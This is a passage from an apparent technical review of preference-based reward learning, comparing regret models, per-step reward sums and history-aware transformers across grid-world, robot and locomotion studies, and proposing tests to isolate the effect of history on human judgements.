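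It is also unclear whether HPL does better because people judge actions by their consequences. On robot-arm tasks, a scripted teacher labelled the clips by adding up rewards, but HPL had higher success rates than the per-step sum model in tests with different numbers of labels. No human judged those clips, so a better account of human judgement can't explain the gain, and the extra information from unlabelled recordings is a more likely explanation. HPL also did better than the alternatives in most tests where the labelled and unlabelled clips came from agents of different skill, as one would expect if those recordings help. Looking further ahead generally improved results up to a point, after which they fluctuated or got worse, perhaps because longer futures are harder to compress.

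### Judging a decision by its regret

HPL credits an action with the outcome in the clip and removes the luck later. The regret model of Knox and colleagues assumes that people see past the luck themselves and judge how good each decision was. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that an agent can expect from state $s$ if it makes the best choices from then on, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the same total if it takes action $a$ first. The regret of a clip is

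$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

A best action adds nothing to the sum, and any other action adds the expected loss from taking it. The Bradley–Terry formula then uses regret with its sign reversed, so the clip with less regret is more likely to win. If actions have certain outcomes, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

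which compares the prospects at the start with the reward collected plus the prospects at the end.

In the earlier task where every step gives a reward of −1, suppose two agents in a grid world start 5 steps from the goal. One takes two steps towards the goal and ends 3 steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other takes two steps in the wrong direction and ends 7 steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both agents' rewards sum to −2, so the sum-of-rewards model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either clip, while the regret model predicts that the person chooses the first clip 98% of the time.

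The two models can also make opposite predictions. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another of a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. Suppose a crash scores −100 and a scrape −5, and that the crash in the first clip has become unavoidable by the end. The first clip has the higher total, 0 against −5. But its regret is 100, because the driver started safe and made a 100-point loss certain. The second clip is better when judged by regret, which is 0 because the driver got the best result still available.

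In the gambling example, the risky action has a regret of 0.8 whether it leads to the good state or the bad one. A person who judged by regret would therefore choose the safe clip over the lucky gamble, reversing the first two of the four labels. They would also call the lucky and unlucky gambles equally good. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or how a question is asked can influence which they judge.

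Regret doesn't require memory of earlier steps, because the loss from an action depends only on the current state and action. A model that sums per-step rewards can therefore represent it exactly.

### The delivery-van study

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online participants a game in which a van drives around a 10 × 10 grid. The player loses 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either event ends the game. Coins add 1 point and roadblocks subtract 1. The instructions gave these values in dollars, and participants played practice games before judging 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

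Among pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward, the researchers checked whether participants' preferences still varied with the change in the van's prospects during each clip. They did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. The regret model also predicted the answers better than the sum did. Its average cross-entropy loss on preferences held back from fitting was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the sum and 0.69 for guessing. But both models predict individual answers weakly. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57% for the regret model and 54% for the sum on the participant's actual answer, compared with 50% for guessing.

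They then learned rewards from the preferences and found the best policy for each. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the sum model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model nearly always scored slightly higher. The researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to help the sum model, which did worse than random driving without them.

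The study is good evidence that people consider where a clip begins and ends. It can't show whether they judge decisions or outcomes, because the van's moves involve no chance and either way of judging would lead to the same preferences. Participants also learned the exact reward in advance. People who label clips of a backflip or a tidy kitchen aren't given an exact reward, and their judgements may be less consistent with any formula.

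### What unlimited labels could reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked whether perfect data would be enough to recover the right behaviour. They call a preference model identifiable if an unlimited set of labels generated by that model, covering every possible pair of equally long clips, is enough to determine which policies are optimal. They proved that the regret model is identifiable.

The proof uses the fact that a clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is a best action. If every pair of clips is labelled, the clips to which no other clip is preferred are therefore those containing only best actions. Together, these clips contain all the best actions for each state, and a policy is optimal exactly when it chooses only from them. Any learned reward that reproduces the labels has the same most-preferred clips, so it has the same optimal policies.

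Preferences based on the sum of rewards can fail to reveal the correct reward function, as a simple gamble shows. A safe action gives 0 points, and a risky action has an even chance of losing 10 points or winning a prize. If the prize is 11 points, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5, so the agent should play safe. A person who always chooses the clip with the higher total ranks winning first, playing safe second and losing last in both cases, so even unlimited labels can't show which prize is correct. If the person chooses the clip with lower regret instead, the labels depend on the prize. They prefer both gambling clips to the safe clip when the prize is 11, and the safe clip to both gambling clips when it is 9.

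This failure occurs only when the labels are perfectly consistent. If people's choices are noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, how often they choose each clip gives information about the size of the prize. Another failure can occur even with noisy labels, in tasks that can end early, because comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward. In the grid world, adding 2 changes the reward for each step from −1 to +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever.

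The proof assumes that people judge by regret and that there are unlimited labels, so it gives a reason to want people to judge this way, but it isn't evidence that they do. The regret model is also harder to fit, because regret depends on the best possible behaviour under the reward, which changes whenever training adjusts the reward. To avoid solving the task again each time, Knox and colleagues computed in advance what a fixed set of policies would encounter, then used the best of those policies to approximate the best possible behaviour. They tested this on small grids and left larger problems to later work.

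### Using regret-based scores as rewards

Many researchers fit a sum of rewards without knowing how their labellers judge. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens if the labellers judge by regret. The model then learns the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, which is each action's regret with the sign reversed. In the grid world, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, whereas the true reward for both is −1.

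If the learned scores match the advantage exactly, using them as rewards is harmless. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so an agent gets the highest total by always taking the best action, however heavily it discounts the future. The scores also make training easier, because the immediate reward already shows which action is best. In simulations, agents learned faster from these scores than from the true reward. But reinforcement learning wasn't necessary, since choosing the highest-scoring action in each state gives the same behaviour.

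The problem comes from errors in the learned scores, particularly the arbitrary constant that comparisons don't determine. If the model learns the grid-world advantages with 1.5 added to each, a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. The model still predicts the same preferences. But an agent gains 1 point each time it steps forwards and back, so it can keep gaining points by never reaching the goal. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action at each step still goes straight to the goal.

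This pattern held more generally in simulated grid worlds. When some loop (a path back to the same state) had a positive total reward, the learned reward favoured never finishing. When every loop had a negative total reward, it favoured finishing, even in tasks where the best policy was to keep going. Across 1,080 runs, the hypothesis was highly predictive of when the two ways of using the scores would perform differently.

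The researchers reduced the problem by letting clips run past the end of the task, with added steps in which nothing happens and the reward is zero. Comparisons with these steps give the scores a common zero point. The best action in each state then scored closer to 0 and the agents did much better, though some bias towards or against finishing the task remained. A preference model can therefore work well even when it is fitted to regret-based labels as if they were based on summed reward, which may explain some of the method's success in practice. All the labels in this study came from a simulated judge that followed the regret model, so the study doesn't show how often human labels cause the same errors.

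The paper applies the same reasoning to language models such as ChatGPT. Their training typically scores each response separately and ignores how it affects later turns. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since rewards should accumulate over a conversation. If the score measures the advantage of a response, it already includes the effect on later turns, and choosing the highest-scoring response is correct.

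### When raters don't know the best action

The regret model assumes that people who label clips can recognise a poor decision, which requires some idea of the best one. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic where people lack expertise. They designed the delivery game so that bad moves were easy to recognise but the best route was usually hard to find, and the regret model still fitted better than the sum-of-rewards model. This suggests that the regret model can work when people's knowledge is incomplete, at least in a simple game whose rules they have just learned.

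Assmus and colleagues propose a less demanding standard, in which the score of a clip of $L$ steps is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1}r(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L)$$

where $\hat Q$ is the person's estimate of everything the agent will earn from the last step onwards, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The person needs to extrapolate from what the agent is doing, but doesn't need to know what an ideal agent would do.

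This score leaves out the agent's prospects at the start, so it can reward an agent for its position instead of its decisions. In the grid world without discounting, suppose the agent usually heads straight for the goal. A clip in which it starts 3 steps away and takes two steps in the wrong direction scores −2 − 5 = −7. A clip in which it starts 10 steps away and takes two steps in the right direction ranks lower, at −2 − 8 = −10. Knox and colleagues used their human data to test a similar score based on the best possible future instead of the agent's likely one, and the regret model did as well or better.

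Assmus and colleagues use their score to train a policy directly from comparisons, without a reward model. They also derive a trade-off in clip length. With longer clips, the rewards the person sees count for more and errors in the guess about the future count for less, but the same viewing time covers fewer clips, so chance differences between them matter more. In a simulated running task, the best length increased with total viewing time, as the analysis predicts. The preferences in these robot tests came from simulated judges, which used the actual rewards from the rest of each recording as their guess about the future. The results therefore support the training method but provide little evidence about whether people judge this way.

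### When raters allow for the agent's limits

Even an expert may have good reason not to judge by the best possible behaviour. In a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) describe a car that can reach its destination quickly along the edge of a cliff or more slowly by a road far from it. The regret model ranks the cliff path higher because a perfect driver would get there sooner. A car trained on that ranking may go over the edge if it steers imperfectly. A person who expects the car to make mistakes would choose the slower road.

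Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the best possible policy in the regret formula with the policy the person believes the agent will follow. They tested the effect of wrong beliefs in a 7 × 7 grid with cliffs, where the agent sometimes took random actions. A simulated labeller assumed a rate of random actions that could differ from the true rate. The table shows the average total reward after training.

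| Labeller assumes | Agent: 0% random | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was 10% random actions, where the labeller who assumed a perfect agent did better. Allowing for mistakes also brought only modest benefits, and in this grid overestimating the agent's randomness lowered scores more than underestimating it. With 30% random actions, a correct belief improved the score from −4.07 to −3.70, while wrongly assuming that much randomness in a perfect agent lowered it from 7.92 to 1.71.

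One study tested whether such beliefs affect the labels people give. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car obey the rules and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, with one clip in each pair showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving did. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. Each group had 46 people after exclusions, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence.

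So the same clip can get a different label from someone with the same goals but a different opinion of the driver. A reward model that processes only the clip can't account for that opinion, even if it processes the whole clip in order, because the labeller may have formed the opinion from an earlier video. Labels may also go out of date. If people favour caution because the agent is clumsy early in training, the reward model may keep rewarding caution after the agent has improved. Dandekar and colleagues recommend collecting labels throughout training and showing labellers typical, unfiltered examples of the agent's current behaviour.

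### Training raters to fit the model

All the proposals so far adapt the model to people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead try to influence how people express their preferences, so that the labels fit the model. They aim to change how people apply their goals to clips without changing the goals themselves.

The researchers tried three ways of bringing people's answers closer to a chosen model. Showing people the calculated sum or regret of each clip worked, but it requires already knowing the reward, so the researchers treat it as a proof of concept. Training people to follow one of the models also worked well. Rewording the question takes the least effort, but it had significant effects only for some models in some settings. In a follow-up, when people had to apply their training to an unfamiliar task, their answers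 did not conform to one of the models. The researchers suggest that the exercise may have been too tiring.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also separate regret from the change in expected return, two models that the original delivery game could not distinguish. The change in expected return adds the reward in the clip to the improvement in the agent's prospects. The two models differ when outcomes depend on chance. In one of their examples, a van that enters a tunnel comes out of another tunnel at random, and one of the exits has a sheep on it. A van that takes the tunnel unwisely but comes out close to the destination scores well on the change in expected return and badly on regret. Telling raters which of the two to judge would remove an ambiguity from the labels.

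Training raters is most useful when the reward model has all the information it needs and the uncertainty is about what people meant by their choice. For the gambling clips, telling raters to ignore luck and judge the decision would lead them to choose the safe action over the lucky gamble, and their labels would then raise the safe action's score. Training raters can't restore history that the record omits, such as the first pinch of salt in the soup.

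## Whether history-aware models rank behaviour differently

If people judge clips partly by what happened earlier, a model that takes the whole clip as input should predict their choices better than one that scores each step separately and adds up the scores. Researchers have mostly tested this indirectly, by training agents on each model's rewards and comparing how well the agents perform. But an agent can do better for reasons unrelated to how people judge, so better performance alone doesn't show that a model predicts people's choices better.

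### Four kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence is a model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons, which are pairs of clips that people have labelled but the model didn't train on. A model that captures more of what people respond to should get more of these pairs right.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether two models rank clips differently. If each model ranks 80% of the pairs of clips correctly, they could agree on every pair or disagree on up to 40% of them, with each model right where the other is wrong. Researchers have to run both models on the same pairs and count the disagreements. This needs no new labels, but it doesn't show which model better matches human judgments.

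Most studies report the task scores of agents trained on each reward model, usually measured by the benchmark's own reward. These scores show how useful the rewards are for training, but not how the models rank behaviour. Two rewards can give every clip the same total and still lead an agent to different choices, as in the gambling example. Models that disagree about mediocre clips may also train equally good agents if they agree about the best behaviour.

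Finally, people can watch the trained agents and say which they prefer. Their choices reflect qualities that the benchmark's reward leaves out, but don't show whether one agent was better because of memory, network size or luck in training.

Five studies compare the models by task score: Kim and colleagues, *PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) and *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Kim and colleagues also include a small test of people's preferences between agents, and *PrefMMT* includes a small test on held-out human comparisons. None of the five reports in its main results how often two models rank the same clips differently, although that count would answer the question most directly.

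### The Preference Transformer's scores

Kim and colleagues trained three models on human comparisons of three-second clips, with 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task. The models were one that sums per-step rewards, the Preference Transformer, and a recurrent model adapted from Early and colleagues. The recurrent model uses history but has no importance weights.

They then trained agents on each model's rewards, using fixed recordings instead of letting the agents try their own actions, and repeated each test 8 times. AntMaze uses the ant in its maze, the locomotion tasks use Hopper and the two-legged walker, and in the manipulation tasks a robot arm lifts a cube or puts a can in a bin. AntMaze and locomotion scores again run from 0 (random) to 100 (expert), and manipulation scores are percentage success rates. The table also gives results with labels from a scripted teacher, which added up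 the benchmark's reward over each clip.

| Tasks | Labels | Per-step sum | Recurrent | Preference Transformer | Benchmark's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Human | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| AntMaze | Scripted | 26.31 | 38.97 | 50.00 | 58.79 |
| Locomotion | Human | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
| Locomotion | Scripted | 79.60 | 85.56 | 80.10 | 84.37 |
| Manipulation | Human | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |
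| Manipulation | Scripted | 77.31 | 73.37 | 77.63 | 78.56 |

With human labels, the Preference Transformer has the highest average among the learned rewards in all three groups. But access to history was not enough to improve the agents, since the recurrent model also reads history and did worse than the per-step sum model on 6 of the 12 tasks. In one of the large mazes it scored 0, while the per-step sum model scored 5.88. Zhao and colleagues, who found the same weakness, suggest that recurrent networks have trouble connecting distant events. A few hundred comparisons may also be too few for such a network to learn what to remember.

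The scripted labels serve as a control because they come from adding up a reward for each step, which ignores order and timing. With these labels, the Preference Transformer still leads the per-step sum model by 23.7 points in the mazes, about four-fifths of its 29.2-point lead with human labels. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses history to produce rewards that guide the agent more helpfully along the way. That would benefit training, but it isn't evidence about what people prefer.

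A weakness of the control is that many of the scripted teacher's labels in the mazes may be arbitrary. The benchmark's reward there is zero except near the goal, so two clips recorded far from the goal have equal totals. The teacher always picks the clip with the higher total, and its definition has no rule for ties.

In locomotion, the Preference Transformer's lead falls from 21.3 points with human labels to 0.5 with scripted ones. We would expect this drop if people's judgements depended on history, but it comes from the two Hopper tasks, where scores varied widely between runs. On one, the transformer was 11 points ahead with human labels and 41 behind with scripted ones, with standard deviations of 24 to 34 points. The other, which uses recordings saved during training, accounts for 18 of the 21 points of the transformer's lead with human labels.

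Other researchers have used the recordings from that second Hopper task, with very different results:

| Study | Source of labels | Per-step sum | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The researchers, 500 comparisons | 11.6 | 84.5 |
| Hindsight Preference Learning | Collected by Kim and colleagues | 64.3 | 77.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Collected by Kim and colleagues, 100 comparisons | 29.7 | 69.2 |
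| Yuan, Hao and colleagues | Paid crowd workers | 87.1 | 22.7 |
| Yuan, Wang and colleagues | The same crowd collection | 27.5 | 78.6 |

The transformer in the last row is PrefMMT, a later design, and the others are the Preference Transformer or a similar network. Versions of the same baseline still differ widely when the labels come from the same source. The last two studies used labels from the same collection and trained their agents with the same algorithm, but their per-step sum models scored 87.1 and 27.5.

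### Who judged, and what they watched

Kim and colleagues labelled the clips themselves because they considered control tasks too demanding for untrained labellers. They report that this took at most ten minutes per task, except for the large mazes and two of the locomotion tasks. Some of the quicker tasks had 500 comparisons, which leaves at most 1.2 seconds on average for each pair of three-second clips. Unless the reported figures contain an error or the videos played much faster than real time, they can't have watched both clips to the end in most pairs. Labels given that quickly would be weak evidence of how people respond to the order of events.

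The researchers also acted as raters when they compared the trained agents. Over 40 trials in the AntMaze tasks, they watched pairs of agents without knowing which reward model had trained each one, and skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally. They preferred the Preference Transformer's agents to those trained with either of the other models.

Human raters may prefer the Preference Transformer's agents in AntMaze simply because those agents reach the goal more often, in which case the preference adds little to the task scores. If the average scores are treated as success rates, 49% for the transformer's agents and 20% for the per-step sum model's, and the two agents succeed independently, at least one reaches the goal in about 60% of trials. Within those trials, only the transformer's agent succeeds 66% of the time, and only the other agent 17% of the time. A rater who cared only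 about reaching the goal would therefore favour the transformer's agent by about four to one. To test whether people also prefer how it moves, raters would have to compare agents that both reach the goal.

Kim and colleagues found high rates of disagreement between their own labels and the scripted teacher's, but this doesn't show whether history-aware models rank behaviour differently either, because the scripted teacher follows a hand-written formula. A per-step sum model fitted to the human labels might disagree with people much less often, and we would need to know that rate. Some of the disagreement may also come from close pairs, because the raters could call two clips equal and the scripted teacher could not.

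Results from Yuan, Hao and colleagues support this distinction. In five Atari games, agents trained on human labels scored higher than agents trained on scripted labels, though the gap was large only in Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and Q*bert (11,302 against 8,171). The reward model was an ordinary image network similar to the one Christiano and colleagues used, so the human labels helped even without a model designed to read whole clips.

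### The same comparison with a crowd

For *Uni-RLHF*, about 100 paid workers with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics compared clips. Yuan, Hao and colleagues gave them instructions and five worked examples for each task, and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on a small set of expert answers. In a test on a driving task, these measures raised the workers' agreement with experts to 98%.

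The researchers then compared a per-step sum model with a transformer based on Kim and colleagues' model. They trained agents with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) and TD3BC, three algorithms that learn from fixed recordings. Kim and colleagues had also used IQL. Each score is an average over three runs. In the table, the transformer's lead is its average score minus the per-step sum model's.

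| Algorithm | Tasks | Per-step sum, crowd labels | Transformer, crowd labels | Transformer's lead, crowd labels | Transformer's lead, scripted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Locomotion | 73.29 | 69.09 | −4.2 | −3.8 |
| IQL | AntMaze | 55.94 | 56.12 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| IQL | Robot hand | 49.33 | 54.08 | +4.8 | +1.9 |
| CQL | Locomotion | 50.14 | 55.65 | +5.5 | +1.2 |
| CQL | AntMaze | 37.06 | 50.14 | +13.1 | +16.3 |
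| CQL | Robot hand | 40.20 | 42.22 | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| TD3BC | Locomotion | 51.86 | 71.76 | +19.9 | −11.5 |
| TD3BC | AntMaze | 23.75 | 25.43 | +1.7 | −6.8 |
| TD3BC | Robot hand | 1.83 | 5.62 | +3.8 | +2.8 |

With IQL, the 29-point lead that Kim and colleagues found for the transformer in the mazes disappears, and the per-step sum model is ahead in locomotion. The locomotion result again depends on one Hopper task, which gave the transformer most of its locomotion lead in Kim and colleagues' results but favours the per-step sum model here. On the other eight locomotion tasks, the transformer leads by 3.3 points.

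Yuan, Hao and colleagues conclude that the transformer is more stable and performs better on average, and suggest that it captures key events more as human judges do. The comparison with scripted labels gives that suggestion some support. The transformer is ahead in eight of the nine rows with crowd labels but in only four with scripted labels, and in seven rows its lead is larger with crowd labels. It may therefore be learning something from human labels that the scripted ones don't contain.

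It is less clear whether that is a response to history. Crowd labels also contain mistakes and disagreements between workers, and a transformer may handle those differently from a smaller network. Most of the leads are small, given that each average covers only three runs.

### A stronger baseline without history

The AntMaze and locomotion recordings in all these studies come from a collection called D4RL. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work which found that agents trained on D4RL can perform well even when the reward is zero, random or negative. Algorithms that learn from fixed recordings avoid actions the recordings don't contain, so if the recorded behaviour is good, the agent may do well whatever the reward. A high score on D4RL is therefore weak evidence that the reward model learned the right thing.

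Choi and colleagues made new recordings of robot-arm tasks to test rewards more strictly, and labelled the clips with a scripted teacher. They compared several methods on eight tasks, with six runs each. The averages over the tasks are:

| Method | 500 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step sum | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| Preference Transformer | 40.9% | 38.7% |
| LiRE | 74.8% | 82.9% |

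On average, the two existing models, the Preference Transformer and the per-step sum model, perform about equally well with 500 comparisons, but the transformer does worse with 1,000. Results vary widely between tasks. With 500 comparisons, the transformer's agents pulled a lever in 82% of attempts, compared with 51% for the per-step sum model's agents, but they succeeded at a sweeping task in 43% of attempts, compared with 80%.

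LiRE (Listwise Reward Estimation), the method that Choi and colleagues propose, keeps a Markovian reward. It changes which clips the teacher compares. Instead of drawing unrelated pairs, it inserts each new clip into a ranked list. The teacher compares the new clip with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until its place is clear. The model then trains on all the pairs whose order follows from the list. LiRE also drops the exponentials from the Bradley–Terry formula:

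$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{R(A)}{R(A)+R(B)}$$

where the rewards are always positive. This new formula already helps without the ranked list. On a dial-turning task with 500 ordinary comparisons, it raised the per-step sum model's success rate from 50% to 77%, above the Preference Transformer's 69%. When Choi and colleagues combined the Preference Transformer with LiRE, performance did not reliably improve. They suggest that the transformer may overfit to the sequence of past steps.

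The scripted teacher judged behaviour by adding up per-step rewards, so these tests can't show whether people's judgements depend on history. They show that a per-step sum model can improve by far more than the usual gap between it and a transformer. When a transformer beats the basic per-step sum model, the result could therefore reflect a weak baseline as much as a need for history.

Choi and colleagues also tested each method on a button-pressing task, using 200 comparisons labelled by one of the researchers. With the new formula, agents succeeded in 91% of attempts when the reward was learned from ranked lists and 43% when it was learned from unrelated pairs. The test didn't include a transformer, but it shows that a Markovian reward can work well with human labels on this task.

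### Later transformers

The Preference Transformer processes states and actions as one sequence. PrefMMT, by Zhao and colleagues, processes them separately and then uses attention to relate them. It can therefore learn, for example, that smooth movement matters more when the object is fragile. Its rewards depend on history, and it adds them up without separate importance weights, although Zhao and colleagues argue that its attention weights already shape the rewards.

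The researchers trained each model on 100 human comparisons per task. They used Kim and colleagues' labels for locomotion and AntMaze and collected their own for four robot-arm tasks. The results are averages over five runs.

| Tasks | Per-step sum | Recurrent | Preference Transformer | PrefMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 69.47 | 66.88 | 83.00 | 88.26 |
| AntMaze | 17.30 | 9.42 | 41.08 | 56.42 |
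| Robot arm | 63.29 | 62.44 | 62.34 | 73.11 |

In locomotion and AntMaze, the Preference Transformer again does much better than the per-step sum model. On the robot-arm tasks it does no better, even though it reads the same history as PrefMMT, so reading history can't fully explain PrefMMT's ten-point lead there. When Zhao and colleagues removed either of PrefMMT's two stages, the robot-arm average fell to about 62%, although the remaining stage still read earlier steps. Removing a stage also makes the network smaller, so some or all of the drop may come from the smaller size rather than the change in design.

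Zhao and colleagues also ran the only test in this group on held-out human comparisons. PrefMMT did not get the best task score on 4 of the 12 tasks. For each of these 4, they collected 50 new comparisons and measured how well the labels correlated with the predictions of PrefMMT and of the model that scored higher. PrefMMT's predictions had the higher correlation on all 4 tasks.

Only one of the four comparisons with PrefMMT, on a window-closing task, used a per-step sum model. The other three used the Preference Transformer, which also takes history into account. On the window-closing task, PrefMMT predicted people's choices better, but the per-step sum model's agents had a slightly higher success rate (75.4% against 74.4%).

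Zhao and colleagues' label coding may have distorted the correlations. They used 1 for a preference for the first clip, 0 for the second and −1 for indecision. If they computed the correlations from these codes, mistaking indecision for a preference for the first clip counts as a bigger error than mistaking it for a preference for the second, even though the order of the clips is arbitrary. Reporting the share of correct predictions would have avoided this problem.

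Yuan, Wang and colleagues extended PrefMMT to handle disagreement between annotators. Their model, PrefMoE, has four parts that can each learn a different standard of judgement, and it combines their rewards in proportions that depend on the clip. For locomotion and AntMaze, they used the *Uni-RLHF* crowd labels. In locomotion, the per-step sum model averaged 60.7, PrefMMT 77.4 and PrefMoE 84.3. In the same order, the averages were 25.6, 48.6 and 55.0 in two mazes, and 62.7%, 73.4% and 74.6% on five robot-arm tasks.

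PrefMMT and PrefMoE read the same steps, so the improvement from one to the other isn't evidence about history. The robot-arm results add little to the earlier ones. Some of the same researchers worked on both studies, and on three of the five tasks the scores for the per-step sum model and PrefMMT match the 2024 figures to one decimal place, so those scores probably come from the same runs.

In one large maze, the per-step sum model scored 6.4 and PrefMoE scored 44.8. Yuan, Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to context that a Markovian model lacks, such as where the ant is heading. But in *Uni-RLHF*, a per-step sum model using labels from the same collection scored 49.9 on the same maze, higher than PrefMoE. A Markovian reward can evidently do well in that maze, whatever lowered the score in the later study. Some of the other explanations also look doubtful. Yuan, Wang and colleagues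 explain why PrefMMT narrowly beats PrefMoE in the medium maze, but their own table shows PrefMoE ahead by 65.1 to 60.4.

The advantage of reading history also depended on label quality. When Yuan, Wang and colleagues flipped an additional 30% of the crowd labels in locomotion, PrefMMT's average fell to 57.0, while a Markovian model that filters out suspicious labels scored 59.8.

Independent researchers have also had mixed results with the Preference Transformer. In the tests of Hindsight Preference Learning on human labels, the Preference Transformer beat the per-step sum model on only two of six tasks.

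### Checks that would isolate the effect

A sharper test would ask people to label only pairs of clips on which two trained models disagree. Suppose a history-reading model gets 85% of pairs right, a per-step sum model gets 80% right, and they disagree on 15%. In every 100 pairs, the history-reading model alone is right on 10 and the per-step sum model alone on 5. A random sample of 50 pairs, the number that Zhao and colleagues used, would contain only about seven or eight disagreements, too few to show which model is better. With 50 labelled disagreements, we would expect people to agree with the history-reading model about 33 times. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time.

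The models should also be the same size. Kim and colleagues enlarged their recurrent model to match the transformer, but their per-step sum model was a network with two layers of 256 units. A single standard transformer layer of that width has about 790,000 weights, roughly ten times as many as that entire network. Researchers could use the same transformer for both models and, in one of them, block attention to every step except the current one. If both models add up their rewards with equal weight, any reliable difference in held-out accuracy must come from access to other steps. Varying the attention window between 1, 10 and 100 steps would then show how far back the useful information lies.

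Shuffling the steps in each clip would separate the effect of order from the other things a whole-clip model can learn. Researchers could train one copy of the model on the original clips and another on clips with their steps in random order, keeping the human labels and each state–action pair unchanged. If the shuffled copy predicts new labels just as well, order contributed nothing. The shuffled copy could still predict better than a model that sums per-step rewards, because some human judgements don't fit a sum but don't depend on order either. For example, a person who judges a clip by its worst moment would give the same verdict after shuffling. Retraining the model is better than shuffling only the test clips, because a model trained on normal movement may predict poorly on scrambled clips for reasons unrelated to human judgement.

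Researchers can also test people directly, with clips that differ in one early event. Take two beginnings, $E$ and $N$, and two endings, $X$ and $Y$, and join them to make four clips. In a per-step sum model, the beginning cancels out when two clips share it:

$$R(E,X)-R(E,Y)=R(N,X)-R(N,Y)$$

A model that sums per-step rewards must therefore prefer the same ending after both beginnings. In the soup example, the beginning is either a pinch of salt ($E$) or a stir ($N$), and the ending is either a pinch of salt ($X$) or a stir ($Y$). People should prefer salting after a stir and stirring after salt. If they reliably reverse their preference in this way, no per-step sum over the recorded states can match their preferences. This conclusion requires the recorded steps in each ending to be identical after both beginnings, which a simulator can ensure by restarting from a saved state. Researchers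 could then check which trained models reproduce the reversal.

If history does matter, adding a history bit to the per-step sum model can help identify which fact was missing. The AntMaze raters had instructions to favour ants that reached the goal "without wandering or falling". A wandering ant may cross the same spot three times, and a Markovian reward gives the third visit the same score as the first if the ant's position and movement are the same. Researchers could add a bit that records whether the ant has already visited its current part of the maze during the clip, then retrain the per-step sum model on the same labels. If this closes the gap with the transformer in held-out accuracy, the transformer's advantage probably came from recognising wandering. Researchers should also test the bit on scripted labels. A scripted teacher that adds up a Markovian reward doesn't penalise return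 visits, so if the bit improved accuracy on those labels too, the gain would have to come from something other than people's dislike of wandering.

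## Training an agent on a history-dependent reward

An agent trained on a reward model's scores can behave badly even if the model tracks earlier events and therefore ranks clips exactly as people do. This can happen when the policy receives only the current state. The reward then depends on earlier events that are missing from the policy's input, so two moments with identical inputs can earn different rewards.

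### A correct reward that the policy cannot use

A smaller version of the key-and-treasure task has a corridor of three squares, with the key on the left, the treasure on the right and the agent starting in the middle. On each of its ten moves, the agent can go one square left, go one square right or stay put. Once it has touched the key, each move that ends on the treasure earns 1 point. The best plan is to touch the key, go straight to the treasure and stay there, which earns 8 points.

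A policy that receives only the agent's position can't follow this plan, because the agent has to go left from the middle square the first time and right the second time. A policy that always goes left from the middle never reaches the treasure, and one that always goes right never gets the key, so both earn 0. A policy that picks left or right at random in the middle, and keeps the agent on the treasure once it gets there, averages about 3.1 points. If the policy also receives one bit recording whether the agent has the key, it can earn all 8.

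The reward is correct in this example, but training estimates what an action is worth in a given state by averaging over past visits to that state. If the agent had the key on 30% of its visits to the treasure, a step there seems to be worth 0.3 points on every visit. An agent on the treasure should stay if it has the key and leave if it doesn't, but the policy has to treat both cases alike.

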